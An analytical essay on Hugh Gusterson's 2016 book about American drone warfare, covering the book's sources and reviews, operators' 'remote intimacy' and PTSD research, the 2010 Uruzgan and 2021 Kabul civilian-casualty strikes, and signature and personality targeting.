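# Hugh Gusterson's "Drone: Remote Control Warfare" (2016): its argument, its reception and the later evidence

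## The book, its sources and its reviewers

*Drone: Remote Control Warfare*, a short book by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson published by MIT Press in 2016, is about the armed drones that the United States has used to kill people in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2001. These drones are aircraft with nobody on board. A crew, usually at a base in the United States, steers the drone over a satellite link, watches the ground through its cameras and fires its missiles. Gusterson finished the manuscript in July 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency, and the book's evidence ends there.

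Gusterson grew up in England and became known for his ethnography of American nuclear weapons scientists, an unusual group for an anthropologist to study when he began in the 1980s. He also helped found the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, which opposed the recruitment of anthropologists for counterinsurgency work in Iraq and Afghanistan. He therefore came to drones with long experience of weapons and their makers, and with known views about those wars.

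In the acknowledgments to *Drone*, Gusterson (2016) traces the book to a chapter on the anthropology of drones that he wrote at the invitation of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista and the philosopher Henry Shue, and to his column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where he tried out some of the arguments. He told Drew Zackary, in an interview for the American Ethnological Society, that the commission came about after MIT Press asked his wife, Allison Macfarlane, for a book on nuclear reactors. She was too busy, and pointed out that her husband kept reading articles about drones. In Milkman's 2017 podcast episode, also called *Drone*, Gusterson explained that the press wanted a short book, early enough to help set the terms of the debate. He wrote it during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Over lunch there, the historian Joan Scott coined "remote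 intimacy", the book's phrase for the closeness that operators can feel to people they watch on screen from thousands of miles away.

### Predator, Reaper and two kinds of drone war

Two aircraft built by the American company General Atomics, the Predator and the Reaper, carried out the strikes that Gusterson describes. Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer who had moved to the United States, designed the Predator. Satellite links and GPS made it the first drone that a crew could control from thousands of miles away. It was first used in 1995, as an unarmed spy plane over Bosnia. It weighed 1,130 pounds and had a modified snowmobile engine and a top speed of 135 miles per hour. In Afghanistan the wind sometimes pushed it backward. But it could stay up for about 24 hours, usually at 10,000 to 15,000 feet, with daylight and infrared cameras in a rotating ball under its nose. Once armed, it carried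 two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Reaper, which followed in 2007, flies twice as fast and twice as high and carries eight times the weight of weapons. Gusterson puts the price of a Predator at about $4.5 million and a Reaper at about $22 million, compared with $47 million for an F-16 fighter.

Although both aircraft are called "unmanned", each takes about 170 people to operate, by Gusterson's figure. Crews near the target area handle takeoff and landing. In between, a crew in the United States controls the aircraft and confers by typed chat with commanders, lawyers and analysts elsewhere.

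The United States had a working armed drone before it decided to use one to kill people. The air force test-fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator at a tank in Nevada in February 2001. An executive order of 1976 then barred the CIA from assassination, and the agency's director, George Tenet, had qualms about killing people from the air. Air force officers who had built their careers in cockpits looked down on drones, and the American ambassador to Israel was publicly condemning Israel's targeted killings. Within a week of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum authorising the killing of al Qaeda operatives. On October 7 a Predator fired at a vehicle outside a building in Afghanistan where the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, was thought to be. Omar escaped. The air force general who believed he was running the operation learned that the drone was there when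 he heard a stranger on the radio clear it to fire.

From there the campaign split in two, and Gusterson's main terms describe the two parts. *Mixed drone warfare* is the use of drones alongside troops and crewed aircraft in a recognised war zone, as in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Pure drone warfare* is the use of drones on their own in countries where the United States is not officially at war, as in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, mostly under the CIA or the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret missions. Pure drone warfare is the exception, though newspapers tend to treat it as typical. By the book's count, about 80 percent of American drone strikes took place over Afghanistan and Iraq, with more than a thousand in Afghanistan alone, against at least 375 in Pakistan and about a dozen in Somalia.

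The one serious objection to the distinction came from an active-duty drone pilot, who appeared in Milkman's podcast under the pseudonym Major Steve Lerman and had flown in support of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He called the distinction unhelpful because no war is fought with drones alone, since every flight depends on intelligence, satellites, other aircraft and somebody on the ground. Gusterson's own figure of 170 people tends to support him, as does the book's remark that American special forces and cruise missiles were also at work in Somalia. Neither term quite fits Libya in 2011 either, where Gusterson counts 145 drone strikes, because NATO jets were also bombing but no American army was on the ground.

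Lerman's objection is about equipment, but the distinction is mainly about law and risk. The United States was fighting an acknowledged war in Afghanistan, and Americans were dying in it (over 6,800 in Afghanistan and Iraq together by April 2014). It was not at war with Yemen, where a villager might never have seen an American soldier. "Pure" is a poor name for this difference, but the difference holds however many satellites are involved.

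Gusterson argues that what an armed drone does to war depends on the people, rules and organisations around it. Drones, he says, have become central to a new American way of fighting insurgents, in which forces watch them for days, map their networks and kill the people who seem important. In practice, he says, the rules for choosing targets loosened, which he calls ethical slippage, and drones killed more civilians than the government admitted. Outside recognised war zones, the strikes became in his view a hybrid of war and police action that neither the laws of war nor the checks in the American Constitution can easily regulate. He also thinks that both sides in the argument over civilian deaths rely on a distinction between civilians and combatants that is close to collapse.

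### What the book rests on

Gusterson told Milkman that, apart from hanging around the edges of a few protests, he had done no participant observation for the book, the anthropologist's usual method of living or working among the people described. He thought it would have made the book richer, but would also have delayed it by four years and might have reduced its impact. In an earlier essay, "Studying Up Revisited", he had argued that anyone who studies powerful institutions must piece together newspaper articles, short interviews, congressional reports and emails, because such institutions seldom let an anthropologist spend time inside them. The air force and the CIA are clear examples of such institutions.

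The book is a synthesis. On page 7 Gusterson says he drew on accounts by operators and victims, and on the work of activists, international lawyers, journalists, military thinkers and academics. Two books were especially important. In an interview with Ash, in *The best books on Drone Warfare*, Gusterson called *Sudden Justice*, by the investigative journalist Chris Woods, his encyclopaedia on the subject. Woods had interviewed people inside the American military, on and off the record, and had reported on strikes in Pakistan from both sides. The other book was *Predator*, a memoir that the drone pilot Matt Martin wrote with a professional writer. It was the only book by an operator that Gusterson knew of. He said that reading it first gave him a strong sense of crews making up stories about the silent figures on their screens, which became one of the main ideas of chapter 3.

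The opening pages show the limits of press reports as evidence. Gusterson sets two accounts of drone strikes side by side. One, from the *New Yorker*, describes the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, leader of the Pakistani Taliban, on a rooftop in South Waziristan, along with eleven other people. The other, from the *Guardian*, reports a congressional hearing at which Rafiq ur Rehman and his two children described the death of his mother, Momina Bibi, in a strike that the press had said killed several militants. Gusterson treats the first as the view of the "executioners", with vision but no sound or smell, and the second as the view of the victims, full of smoke, screaming and pain. The contrast is effective, but much of the detail in the first account came from Pakistan's interior minister, who watched the video later and described it to the reporter. The passage is therefore weak evidence of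 what the people who launched the missiles saw and no evidence of what they felt, though it is good evidence of how an American magazine portrayed a drone strike.

The book's other sources need the same care. Official speeches are reliable evidence of what the Obama administration claimed, which is most of what the chapter on law needs. Reports by journalists, human rights groups and the United Nations can establish that a particular strike killed particular civilians, though it is harder to derive a total from such cases. An operator's memoir shows how the work affected one person, but not how common that reaction was. Martin's experience is also a better guide to the mixed warfare of Iraq than to the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, from which no comparable memoir existed. Nobody cited in the book observed both a drone crew and the village below over the same months, which is roughly what testing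 the book's claims about misreading would require.

Lerman thought that secrecy skews the record because serving crews need permission to talk. Outside experts therefore tell the story on their behalf, he told Milkman, "and they just don't get it right". Gusterson had some evidence to the contrary. He told Zackary that military veterans in New York had invited him to read from the book and found their struggles accurately portrayed, and that two or three drone operators had come up to him and seemed to like it. Readers who seek out an author are not a representative sample, and Lerman is only one aggrieved pilot. The book's picture of operators seemed plausible to some of them and wrong to at least one.

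The book also shows occasional signs of haste. Its first page says John Brennan was director of the CIA when he publicly acknowledged the drone strikes in 2012, but he was then Obama's counterterrorism adviser and became director the following year. The error does not affect the book's argument.

### The debt to Chamayou

*A Theory of the Drone*, by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, was both a source for Gusterson's book and a rival to it. Gusterson told Ash that he was dismayed when it came out. He would have liked the title for himself, and it contained so many of his starting ideas that he thought of giving up. He took his epigraph from Chamayou, a line about how the drone upsets the available categories. That idea runs through the whole book, in questions such as whether an operator in Nevada has been in combat and whether a strike in Yemen is war or policing. Both writers also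 dwell on the absence of shared danger. Chamayou considers a fight in which one side cannot be hurt closer to hunting than to war, and the New Statesman (2015) summarised his view as a passage from asymmetrical war to war that is "absolutely unilateral".

Gusterson told Ash that Chamayou exaggerates the power of drones, seems unaware of the countermeasures their targets take, and misses the difference between recognised war zones and places like Yemen. In war zones such as Iraq and Afghanistan, Americans were far from invulnerable. *The Appeal of Drones*, an excerpt from Gusterson's first chapter published by the Institute for Advanced Study, describes the countermeasures. Insurgents changed phones, used couriers, and hid under bridges, where they switched cars. In 2009 Shia fighters in Iraq used $29.95 software to pick up unencrypted video from American drones. In 2011 Iran captured an American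 surveillance drone intact. Gusterson also suggests that the turn to drones might show American weakness as much as strength, since ground wars had gone so badly that the United States retreated into the air and left the ground to its enemies.

This correction is useful but limited, because an insurgent who hides under a bridge saves himself without endangering the drone's crew. Chamayou's claim of one-sidedness fails in Iraq and Afghanistan because insurgents could attack other Americans there. It largely holds for the stand-alone campaigns, as Gusterson conceded to Ash. Gusterson's better reply is that people who cannot hit the drone may attack another target. Al Qaeda did so in Afghanistan, where a suicide bomber killed a CIA station chief and several other agents. The book records that Obama then doubled the rate of strikes on Pakistan.

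### The reviews

Reviews were mostly favourable. The longest and warmest was *Hugh Gusterson, Drone*, by the political scientist Kurt Jacobsen in the journal *Logos*. Jacobsen ranked the book among the most careful and concise of the many on drones. He praised Gusterson for properly crediting other investigators, explaining why decent people in the chain of command accept bad rationalisations, and taking apart the administration's legal case. He also liked the comparison between drones and suicide bombers, both of which remove the mutual risk of combat. His praise deserves slightly less weight because his review is far angrier than the book, in which Gusterson was trying to avoid polemic. The comparison of drone crews with Nazi camp guards and the running parallel with Vietnam are Jacobsen's own.

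The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* was cooler about *Drone* (2016). Its review called the book "short, astute, and disapproving", credited Gusterson with conceding that drones are more accurate than crewed aircraft, and thought that some readers would find the suicide-bomber analogy very unsettling. It also described the book as an "insightful editorial" that is less interested in whether drones work than in what they do to the ethics of war. Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes only the word "insightful" from this review. The same page quotes *Prospect* magazine calling it an "excellent book" which argues that drones have fundamentally transformed the nature of war, but that quotation may also have been trimmed.

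Connor (2017), in *Reconsidering drone warfare*, a review for the history of science journal *Endeavour*, found the book's frame "narrow, but concise and well-reasoned". He read it as an argument for returning armed drones to the conventional battlefield, but suspected that the moment for a nuanced reassessment had passed, as American drones had struck Yemen within hours of Donald Trump's inauguration. Gusterson also told Ash that an army officer had written a favourable review, due to appear in the US Army's journal *Military Review*. He mentioned it while remarking that people in the military are often the ones who feel most strongly that drones are cowardly, because soldiers feel that honourable combat exposes both sides to danger. The book won the 2017 Roy C. Palmer Civil Liberties Prize and was still being reviewed in 2019, when Wirtz wrote about it in the espionage journal *Intelligence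 and National Security*.

Gusterson does raise the issue of effectiveness, the subject of the complaint from *Publishers Weekly*. At the end of the published excerpt from chapter 1, he asks whether drones achieve American goals at all, and accuses almost all commentators of burying the question. He points out that nobody has yet controlled a population from the air alone, although the British tried it in Iraq in the 1920s. But when Ash asked him whether drone strikes cause more problems than they solve, he said that the question was in some ways unanswerable. He said there was very good evidence of mass resentment and clear evidence that strikes had helped al Qaeda to recruit, but he could not say whether the net result was a gain or a loss.

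This is hard to reconcile with the book's conclusion. On page 160, as Connor reports it, Gusterson concludes that the strategic gain from pure drone warfare does not justify the harm to its targets, bystanders and operators. But he cannot weigh that harm against a gain he has declared unknowable. His conclusion can be defended, if at all, by the rule about the burden of proof that he stated to Ash, which is that those who favour the strikes must produce evidence that they work. That rule is reasonable when people are being killed, but it is a moral premise, and it will not persuade a reader who expects the critics to prove their case first.

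Gusterson writes on page 7 that he does not intend "to make a case for or against drones" but to reframe the debate. He keeps to this on drones as such, but not on strikes outside war zones. He told Zackary that he would not ban drones, and that if he were on the ground he would sometimes rather have one overhead than an F-16. When Zackary suggested that the book avoids polemic, Gusterson said that its most polemical part was the discussion of whether strikes outside war zones are legal. He concludes there that they are not, and he said he put the discussion near the end in the hope that readers would trust him by then. The word "executioners", on page 3, is not neutral either, and by 2017 he was telling Milkman that the United States had developed a cowardly mode of warfare. "Disapproving" is a fair description of his view of the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, but not of his view of drone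 use in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Gusterson returned to the subject in *Drone Warfare in Waziristan and the New Military Humanism* (2019), an article in a *Current Anthropology* supplement on cultures of militarism. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan fell mainly on Waziristan, on the Afghan border, so the article deals with the pure kind of drone war. *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019), a notice from the Elliott School of International Affairs at his own university, describes the article's theme as the contradiction between ethical slippage and "drone essentialism", his term for the mistaken belief that a drone's technical features determine its effects.

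## The people behind a strike and what they see on screen

The crew that fires a missile is a small part of the workforce needed to operate a drone. Gusterson's figure of about 170 people for each drone comes from *Foreign Policy* magazine, which counted 168 for a Predator. About 70 of them work at airfields near the patrol area, in countries such as Turkey, Djibouti and Niger. They maintain the aircraft, attach its missiles and fly the takeoffs and landings. A pilot in the United States would be more likely to crash during a takeoff or landing because a signal takes about two seconds to reach the drone.

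Once the drone is out of the airfield's line of sight, the local team hands control to a crew in the United States. The crew's commands travel through cables under the Atlantic to a station in Europe, which relays them by satellite. The video comes back by the same route. If the link fails, the drone flies in circles until the link returns.

The American crew sits in a trailer eight feet wide and thirty feet long. A pilot steers the drone, a sensor operator works the camera and the targeting laser, and an intelligence analyst sits with them. The camera's video may also reach an air operations centre in Qatar, teams of video analysts elsewhere in the United States, officers near the target, and controllers who keep other aircraft out of the way. They can all confer by radio or in chat rooms. Military lawyers join the discussion of likely civilian deaths, and a program called Bugsplat estimates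 the destruction each missile would cause from each angle.

### The "Rocket Man" strike

Gusterson's main example (pages 38 to 40) is the first kill by Matt Martin, the Predator pilot whose memoir he relies on throughout. Martin had followed a man with a mortar, whom he nicknamed Rocket Man, through Sadr City in Iraq. The man, who was driving an old Ford, parked in the courtyard of a house. A joint terminal attack controller, a soldier on the ground who directed air attacks, cleared Martin to fire. But both men worried about the neighbours, so Martin kept circling, hoping the car would go back to the open road.

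When fuel ran low, Martin worked out that the courtyard's brick wall would absorb much of the blast if he hit the middle of the yard. He flew the drone about 12 kilometres away and turned back. At 10 kilometres he told his sensor operator, Juan Abado, to point the laser that would guide the missile, and at 8.7 kilometres he fired. A missile takes 15 to 30 seconds to arrive. In the final seconds an old man walked into view along the wall, and the missile hit exactly where Martin had aimed it.

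Martin doubted that the bomber crews over Dresden had agonised as much as he did over one man in a car. His account supports the idea that a drone gives its crew time to be careful, but it also shows that nobody could call the missile back once it was fired. In the passages Gusterson quotes, no lawyer or general takes part, and Martin estimates the blast himself.

On another day, his crew tracked a boat on the Tigris to a hidden store of weapons, but the army brigade in charge of the area would not approve a strike until its own officers had seen the video, and the men got away. Peter Singer, an analyst of military robotics whom Gusterson quotes, complains that generals now want to inspect each scene personally and that it is often unclear whose orders come first. Extra viewers are also less of a safeguard than they seem, since most of them are watching the same silent video.

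### Does distance make killing easier?

Many critics of drones think they make killing too easy. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian organisation, warned of a "PlayStation mentality", in which operators see blips on a screen instead of human beings. The argument owes much to Dave Grossman, a former US Army lieutenant colonel. In *On Killing*, Grossman reports that many infantrymen in the Second World War never fired their rifles, even under attack, and argues that people strongly resist killing someone whose face they can see. He charts how killing gets easier with distance, from hand-to-hand combat to bombing from the air. By that reasoning, a drone operator 8,000 miles away should find it at least as easy as a bomber crew does.

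Gusterson replies that miles are a poor measure of how remote a drone crew is from the people it kills. A nuclear missile officer in a Montana bunker is about as far from his potential victims as a drone pilot is, but he would never see them. A drone crew may watch a man for days, kill him, and then keep the drone circling to count the bodies. Brandon Bryant, a former drone operator, grabbed his own leg as he told an interviewer about a man who had lost one in a strike. Bryant had watched on an infrared camera as the man bled and his body cooled until it was the same colour as the ground.

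Gusterson calls this closeness *remote intimacy*, and others have since described it too. The psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm said in Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) that crews follow some targets for months or even years, see them play football and eat with their families, and then may get an order to kill them the next day. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of Royal Air Force Reaper crews, describes how physical and psychological distance had grown together through the history of weapons. It adds that snipers, special forces and intelligence staff have experienced elements of the same dynamic, so it is probably not unique to drones.

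Gusterson also points out that Martin was satisfied with some of his kills and tormented by others, though he watched all of them from the same distance. Martin wrote about his first strike: "The Rocket Man had it coming. The old man did not." In a later strike, two boys on one bicycle rode into the picture just after he had fired, and he remembered giving his little sister a ride in Indiana. Gusterson concludes on page 77 that operators feel jubilation or anguish depending on whether they believe the target deserved to die.

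His own witnesses do not all fit this rule. One operator, quoted on page 73, felt remorse over Taliban fighters he had orders to kill, because they were "good daddies". The man Bryant watched bleed to death was, by Gusterson's account, an insurgent, but the image still haunted Bryant. The old man and the boys in Martin's cases had done nothing wrong, but Martin also hit them by accident, and either fact could explain his distress.

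Gusterson's reply to Grossman has a larger gap. Grossman's thesis is about reluctance to kill, but most of Gusterson's evidence is about grief afterwards. Martin hesitated for the sake of the neighbours, but he had no qualms about killing Rocket Man. The book's best evidence of reluctance is a single operator who, after her first kill, risked a court martial rather than fire again. Gusterson shows that "PlayStation" is a bad description of how the work feels to many of the people who do it, but not that distance leaves people as reluctant to kill as they were before. On page 47 he says that drones make killing "both easier and harder".

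In *A Playstation Mentality to Killing*, an exploratory study with 11 interviews, Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers raised the concern that comparing drone warfare to video games could stigmatise drone pilots who develop mental health problems. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times. The Pentagon soon cancelled the medal.

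### Filling in the story

The video has no sound and seldom shows a face, so crews make up stories about who the people below are and what they deserve. Gusterson calls this *remote narrativization*. Martin once watched an Iraqi working on a road with a broom and a broken shovel. He wondered whether the man was planting a bomb, but decided that he was mending the road in the hope of reviving a disused mosque. Then an American convoy drove past and broke up the surface again. Martin saw the man's shoulders drop and felt sorry for him. He may have been right, but he had no way of knowing about the mosque or whether the man was dejected or enraged.

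Remote intimacy is a feeling of closeness to someone, whereas remote narrativization is a guess about them. The two often occur together, as they did with the road mender, but a guess can also be about a building. Martin guessed that one building was probably a law office from a sign that was in Arabic and that he could not make out. The distinction matters because after hours of watching, a crew can feel that it knows people when it has only become used to its own story about them.

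### The convoy in Uruzgan

The book's main example of a fatal story comes from an American attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010 (pages 67 to 70). Civilians, including shopkeepers, students and people who needed medical treatment, had set out before dawn in three vehicles, travelling together in case one broke down. An American special forces team was nearby, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that insurgents might be about to attack it. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) shows that the watchers included a Predator crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship overhead and the team on the ground. The Predator tracked the convoy for four and a half hours.

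Early on, the crew saw people who seemed to be kneeling on blankets, thought they were praying, and treated prayer as a sign of insurgents. When one driver flashed his headlights at another, the gunship's pilot called it signalling. The camera operator first thought one shape might be a warm spot where a man had been sitting, but fifteen minutes later it was taken for a rifle. Gusterson points out that even a real rifle would have proved little, since many Afghan civilians carry them.

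Reports of children met much more resistance. When a screener in Florida said he had seen a child, the camera operator swore and said he did not think they had "kids out at this hour". The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call out children than rifles. The screeners later reported 21 men of military age and two possible children, whom the crew described as adolescents or teenagers. A soldier on the ground replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. By then the convoy was driving away from the American troops, and the people watching decided it was trying to outflank the troops.

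Time was also short. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a detailed reconstruction of the attack, the gunship's commander warned at 5:31 a.m. that he could stay for five more minutes at most unless he had a target to fire on.

Villagers counted 23 dead, including children of three and four. The American figure was 15 or 16, and the military conceded that they were civilians. Gusterson writes only that "an attack was called in". The Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by 'friendly fire' in Afghanistan* (2011) reports that helicopters fired the missiles. The omission matters for anyone who counts the attack as a drone strike, but it does not weaken his point about interpretation, because the drone crew misdescribed the convoy and other people acted on that description.

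Gusterson argues that the watchers had decided these people were insurgents and then interpreted each ambiguous sight to fit. The military's own investigators had already reached largely the same conclusion. They found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). They also blamed commanders on the ground. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO forces, punished six officers.

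Gusterson goes too far when he says (p. 70) that the participants confirmed one another's mistakes instead of checking and questioning one another. The screeners did question the crew, about the point that should have stopped the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, the pilot and the army captain who called in the strike disregarded their warnings. The screeners were right to doubt, but others in the network gave their doubts too little weight, so the failure was one of authority as well as perception.

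The crew may have wanted to shoot before they believed there was a threat. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, thought that they were "out to employ weapons no matter what". If so, they would have been more likely to see rifles. The transcripts cannot show whether their belief in the threat caused their wish to fire or resulted from it.

### Kabul, 2021

Five years after the book came out, an American drone strike in Kabul repeated much of this pattern. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation from Afghanistan, American forces followed a car for eight hours and then destroyed it. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children, according to the ACLU, which represented his employer. Two days later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it appeared to have been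 a "righteous" strike, according to PBS's *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, led the official inquiry and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The full report is classified. The public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), states that those involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, based on intelligence and its movements over the eight hours. It attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, is close to what Gusterson calls a frame. Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. Janes reported that he thought the mistake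 was connecting it to that house and that car.

The Kabul strike is good evidence for Gusterson's claim that long surveillance can entrench an error instead of correcting it, but it does not support his whole account. In Uruzgan people saw children and explained them away, whereas in Kabul, CBS News reported, a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch and nobody noticed. No public transcript shows whether the crew felt close to Ahmadi or judged him morally. The belief that led to the strike seems to have begun with a warning of an attack, rather than with stories invented by a lonely crew. The warning was easy to believe because a bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans.

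Said urged reporters not to generalise from a "very unique" strike, carried out quickly and under high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The strike's resemblance to Uruzgan supports that argument. In both cases, after a warning, observers watched for hours and mistook ordinary behaviour for preparation for an attack. However, people study these two attacks because they went wrong. They show how such an error happens, but not how often it happens or whether drone crews make it more often than soldiers at a checkpoint.

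### Stress, PTSD and moral injury

If operators feel close to the people they kill, some may suffer for it, and the book's anecdotes are grim. Bryant stopped his car on the way home from his first kill, broke down sobbing and called his mother. He said that a colleague drank a whole bottle of whiskey after every kill. Martin found the daily change from war to family life so jarring that he was partly relieved to be sent to Iraq. The air force prefers to blame its crews' stress on long shifts and this daily change, which Gusterson considers a plausible partial explanation.

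Gusterson's main figures come from a 2011 Pentagon study of 840 operators. Between 46 and 48 percent reported high stress, 17 percent were clinically distressed and 4 percent had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. High stress was thus far more common than PTSD, the disorder that newspapers most often mention. Gusterson warns on page 79 that the evidence is open to dispute.

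A later survey of 1,084 air force operators found almost the same rate, with 4.3 percent reporting symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) compares this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment and about 1 percent among drone operators in official medical records. Either many operators with symptoms avoid doctors, or questionnaires count people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

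Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk was 34 percent lower. They were also 35 percent less likely to be screened for PTSD, which might hide some cases, though those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. Army drones mostly scout for ground units, so the result may not apply to air force crews who spend years on strikes.

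Among those air force crews, the risk seems to depend on the job. Medical records from 2003 to 2019 show that drone pilots were diagnosed with mental disorders or behavioural problems at less than half the rate of people in other air force jobs. Their sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, who watch the same screens, had a 32 percent higher risk of PTSD. The air force grounds pilots who receive such a diagnosis, at least temporarily, so they have a strong reason not to report symptoms.

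Results from Israel are harder to use. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical PTSD among 41 operators. Those with more than three years in the job had an average depression score of 5.69, against 2.58 for newer operators, though both averages were well within the normal range. The volunteers belonged to a small community and may have feared being recognized. Burnout could also explain the difference in scores.

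Two reviews reach more pessimistic conclusions. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues concluded in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (2023) that drone crews generally show more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of conventional military aircraft. Xue, Sun and colleagues state in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026) that operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, or more often. The second review's figures are unreliable. It gives the army study's PTSD rate as 8.2 percent, but Nelson and colleagues report 3.26 percent.

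Both reviews also discuss *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's own sense of right. Gusterson draws on the same idea in chapter 3. He cites the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who led the effort to understand PTSD in this way, and the anthropologist Erin Finley, who found that PTSD among Iraq veterans often had less to do with the amount of violence than with its senselessness, or with guilt over a death. The idea fits drone crews well, since they are in no danger themselves but see what they have done. It would also explain how an operator can be badly hurt and still not meet a definition of PTSD based on threats to life. But it makes the claim harder to test. Moral injury has to be measured directly, because low rates of PTSD are not evidence for or against it.

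Congress has now ordered the Pentagon to study PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury among drone crews. The defence budget law for 2026 requires a report by December 2026. The study must compare the crews with conventional aircrews and with troops in non-flying roles, and it must include the analysts who study the video and assess targets. The anthropologist Georgia Butcher, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), called the inclusion of analysts long overdue and suggested adding the communications staff, who see the same pictures. The study will still depend on what people are willing to admit, and DefenseScoop notes that operators may keep their troubles to themselves if they think they could lose their jobs by speaking up.

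## Why accurate weapons still killed civilians

Chapter 4 of Gusterson's book opens with the argument that drones should kill fewer civilians than jets. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch made it at a conference in 2011, to the surprise of part of the audience. He said that a jet pilot who is short of fuel has to decide quickly, but a drone can circle for hours while people in several places study the video and consult lawyers. Peter Singer makes a similar comparison with the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO pilots who were spotting targets put their planes on autopilot and wrote down coordinates with a grease pencil. Another plane usually came to drop the bomb, and by then the target might have moved or civilians might have arrived.

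Obama's officials treated this argument about what drones can do as proof of what they had done. John Brennan claimed in 2011 that drone strikes had not killed a single civilian, and John Kerry, as secretary of state, said that they hit only "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level". Gusterson calls this mistake *drone essentialism*, the belief that a weapon's technical features determine its effects. He points out that police officers have killed people by using "nonlethal" weapons recklessly. Similarly, the number of civilians a drone kills depends on its crew's orders and training, the pressure from commanders and the habits of the organisation that flies it. He therefore calls a drone a *sociotechnical ensemble* (p. 92), meaning the machine together with these human and organisational influences.

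Gusterson's example is Britain. Until late 2015 it used armed drones only in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, because its government held that strikes outside established war zones would break international law. Then a British drone struck a target in Syria. The example shows that law and policy determine where a drone fires, but it provides no evidence of how many civilians die in each strike.

Gusterson writes on page 102 that German intelligence officers in Afghanistan would not pass on a phone's location as a target unless someone confirmed who was holding it at that moment. The areas under German responsibility had far fewer targeted killings than areas run by other members of the same alliance. But the Germans were in charge of the north, which was calmer than the south, so this requirement probably explains only part of the difference.

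Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre close to the US military, used classified intelligence on Afghanistan to compare drone strikes with strikes by crewed jets. He reportedly concluded that the drone strikes were ten times as likely to kill civilians. Gusterson warns that the study's secrecy makes its methods hard to judge. If the figure is right, drones are not inherently safer for civilians, though the difference may be due to commanders giving drones different targets or their crews less training, rather than to the aircraft themselves.

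### How targeting loosened

Obama told an online audience in 2012 that drones were aimed at "people who are on a list of active terrorists". Attacks on named people on an approved list are called *personality strikes*. According to the journalist Jeremy Scahill, officials took just under 60 days to build and approve a file on each target, and then had 60 days to kill him before permission expired. Scahill claims that officials were more tempted to cut corners as the deadline approached. Few of the people killed were leaders. Reuters found in 2010 that, of about 500 people the CIA believed it had killed in two years, 14 were top-tier militants and 25 mid- to high-level organisers.

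In 2008 President Bush approved *signature strikes* on unidentified people whose behaviour looks like that of militants. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, had proposed them because Taliban fighters were crossing from Pakistan into Afghanistan and the Pakistani army was not stopping them. State Department officials complained to the *New York Times* that the CIA would take three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp, and that a man loading fertiliser onto a truck might be a bombmaker or a farmer. Gusterson says that most strikes were signature strikes.

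The government's method of counting made mistakes hard to notice. CIA analysts complained that the White House treated every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. Under such a rule, a strike that killed a group of innocent men would be recorded as a success. *The Drone Legacy*, an account of leaked military documents, reports that files on Afghanistan support the charge that officials hid civilian deaths by how they classified unidentified bodies.

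Some drone crews kept their aircraft overhead after a strike and fired on the people who came to help, assuming that rescuers must be allies of the dead. Others attacked the funerals of those killed. Gusterson treats these "double-tap" strikes as a form of signature strike, because the crews again inferred guilt from behaviour. One aid organisation made its staff wait six hours before going to the site of a strike.

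Personality strikes could also hit the wrong person, because the military often identified its target by his phone. Drone cameras could not match a face to a photograph, and the United States had few reliable agents near insurgent leaders. Aircraft therefore searched for the signals of phones that intelligence agencies had linked to the Taliban. *Der Spiegel* reported that if a suspect said his own name once on a monitored call, analysts treated the voice match as positive identification for the next 24 hours. Some militants responded by using as many as 16 SIM cards. Others, unaware of the danger, lent their phones to friends or children.

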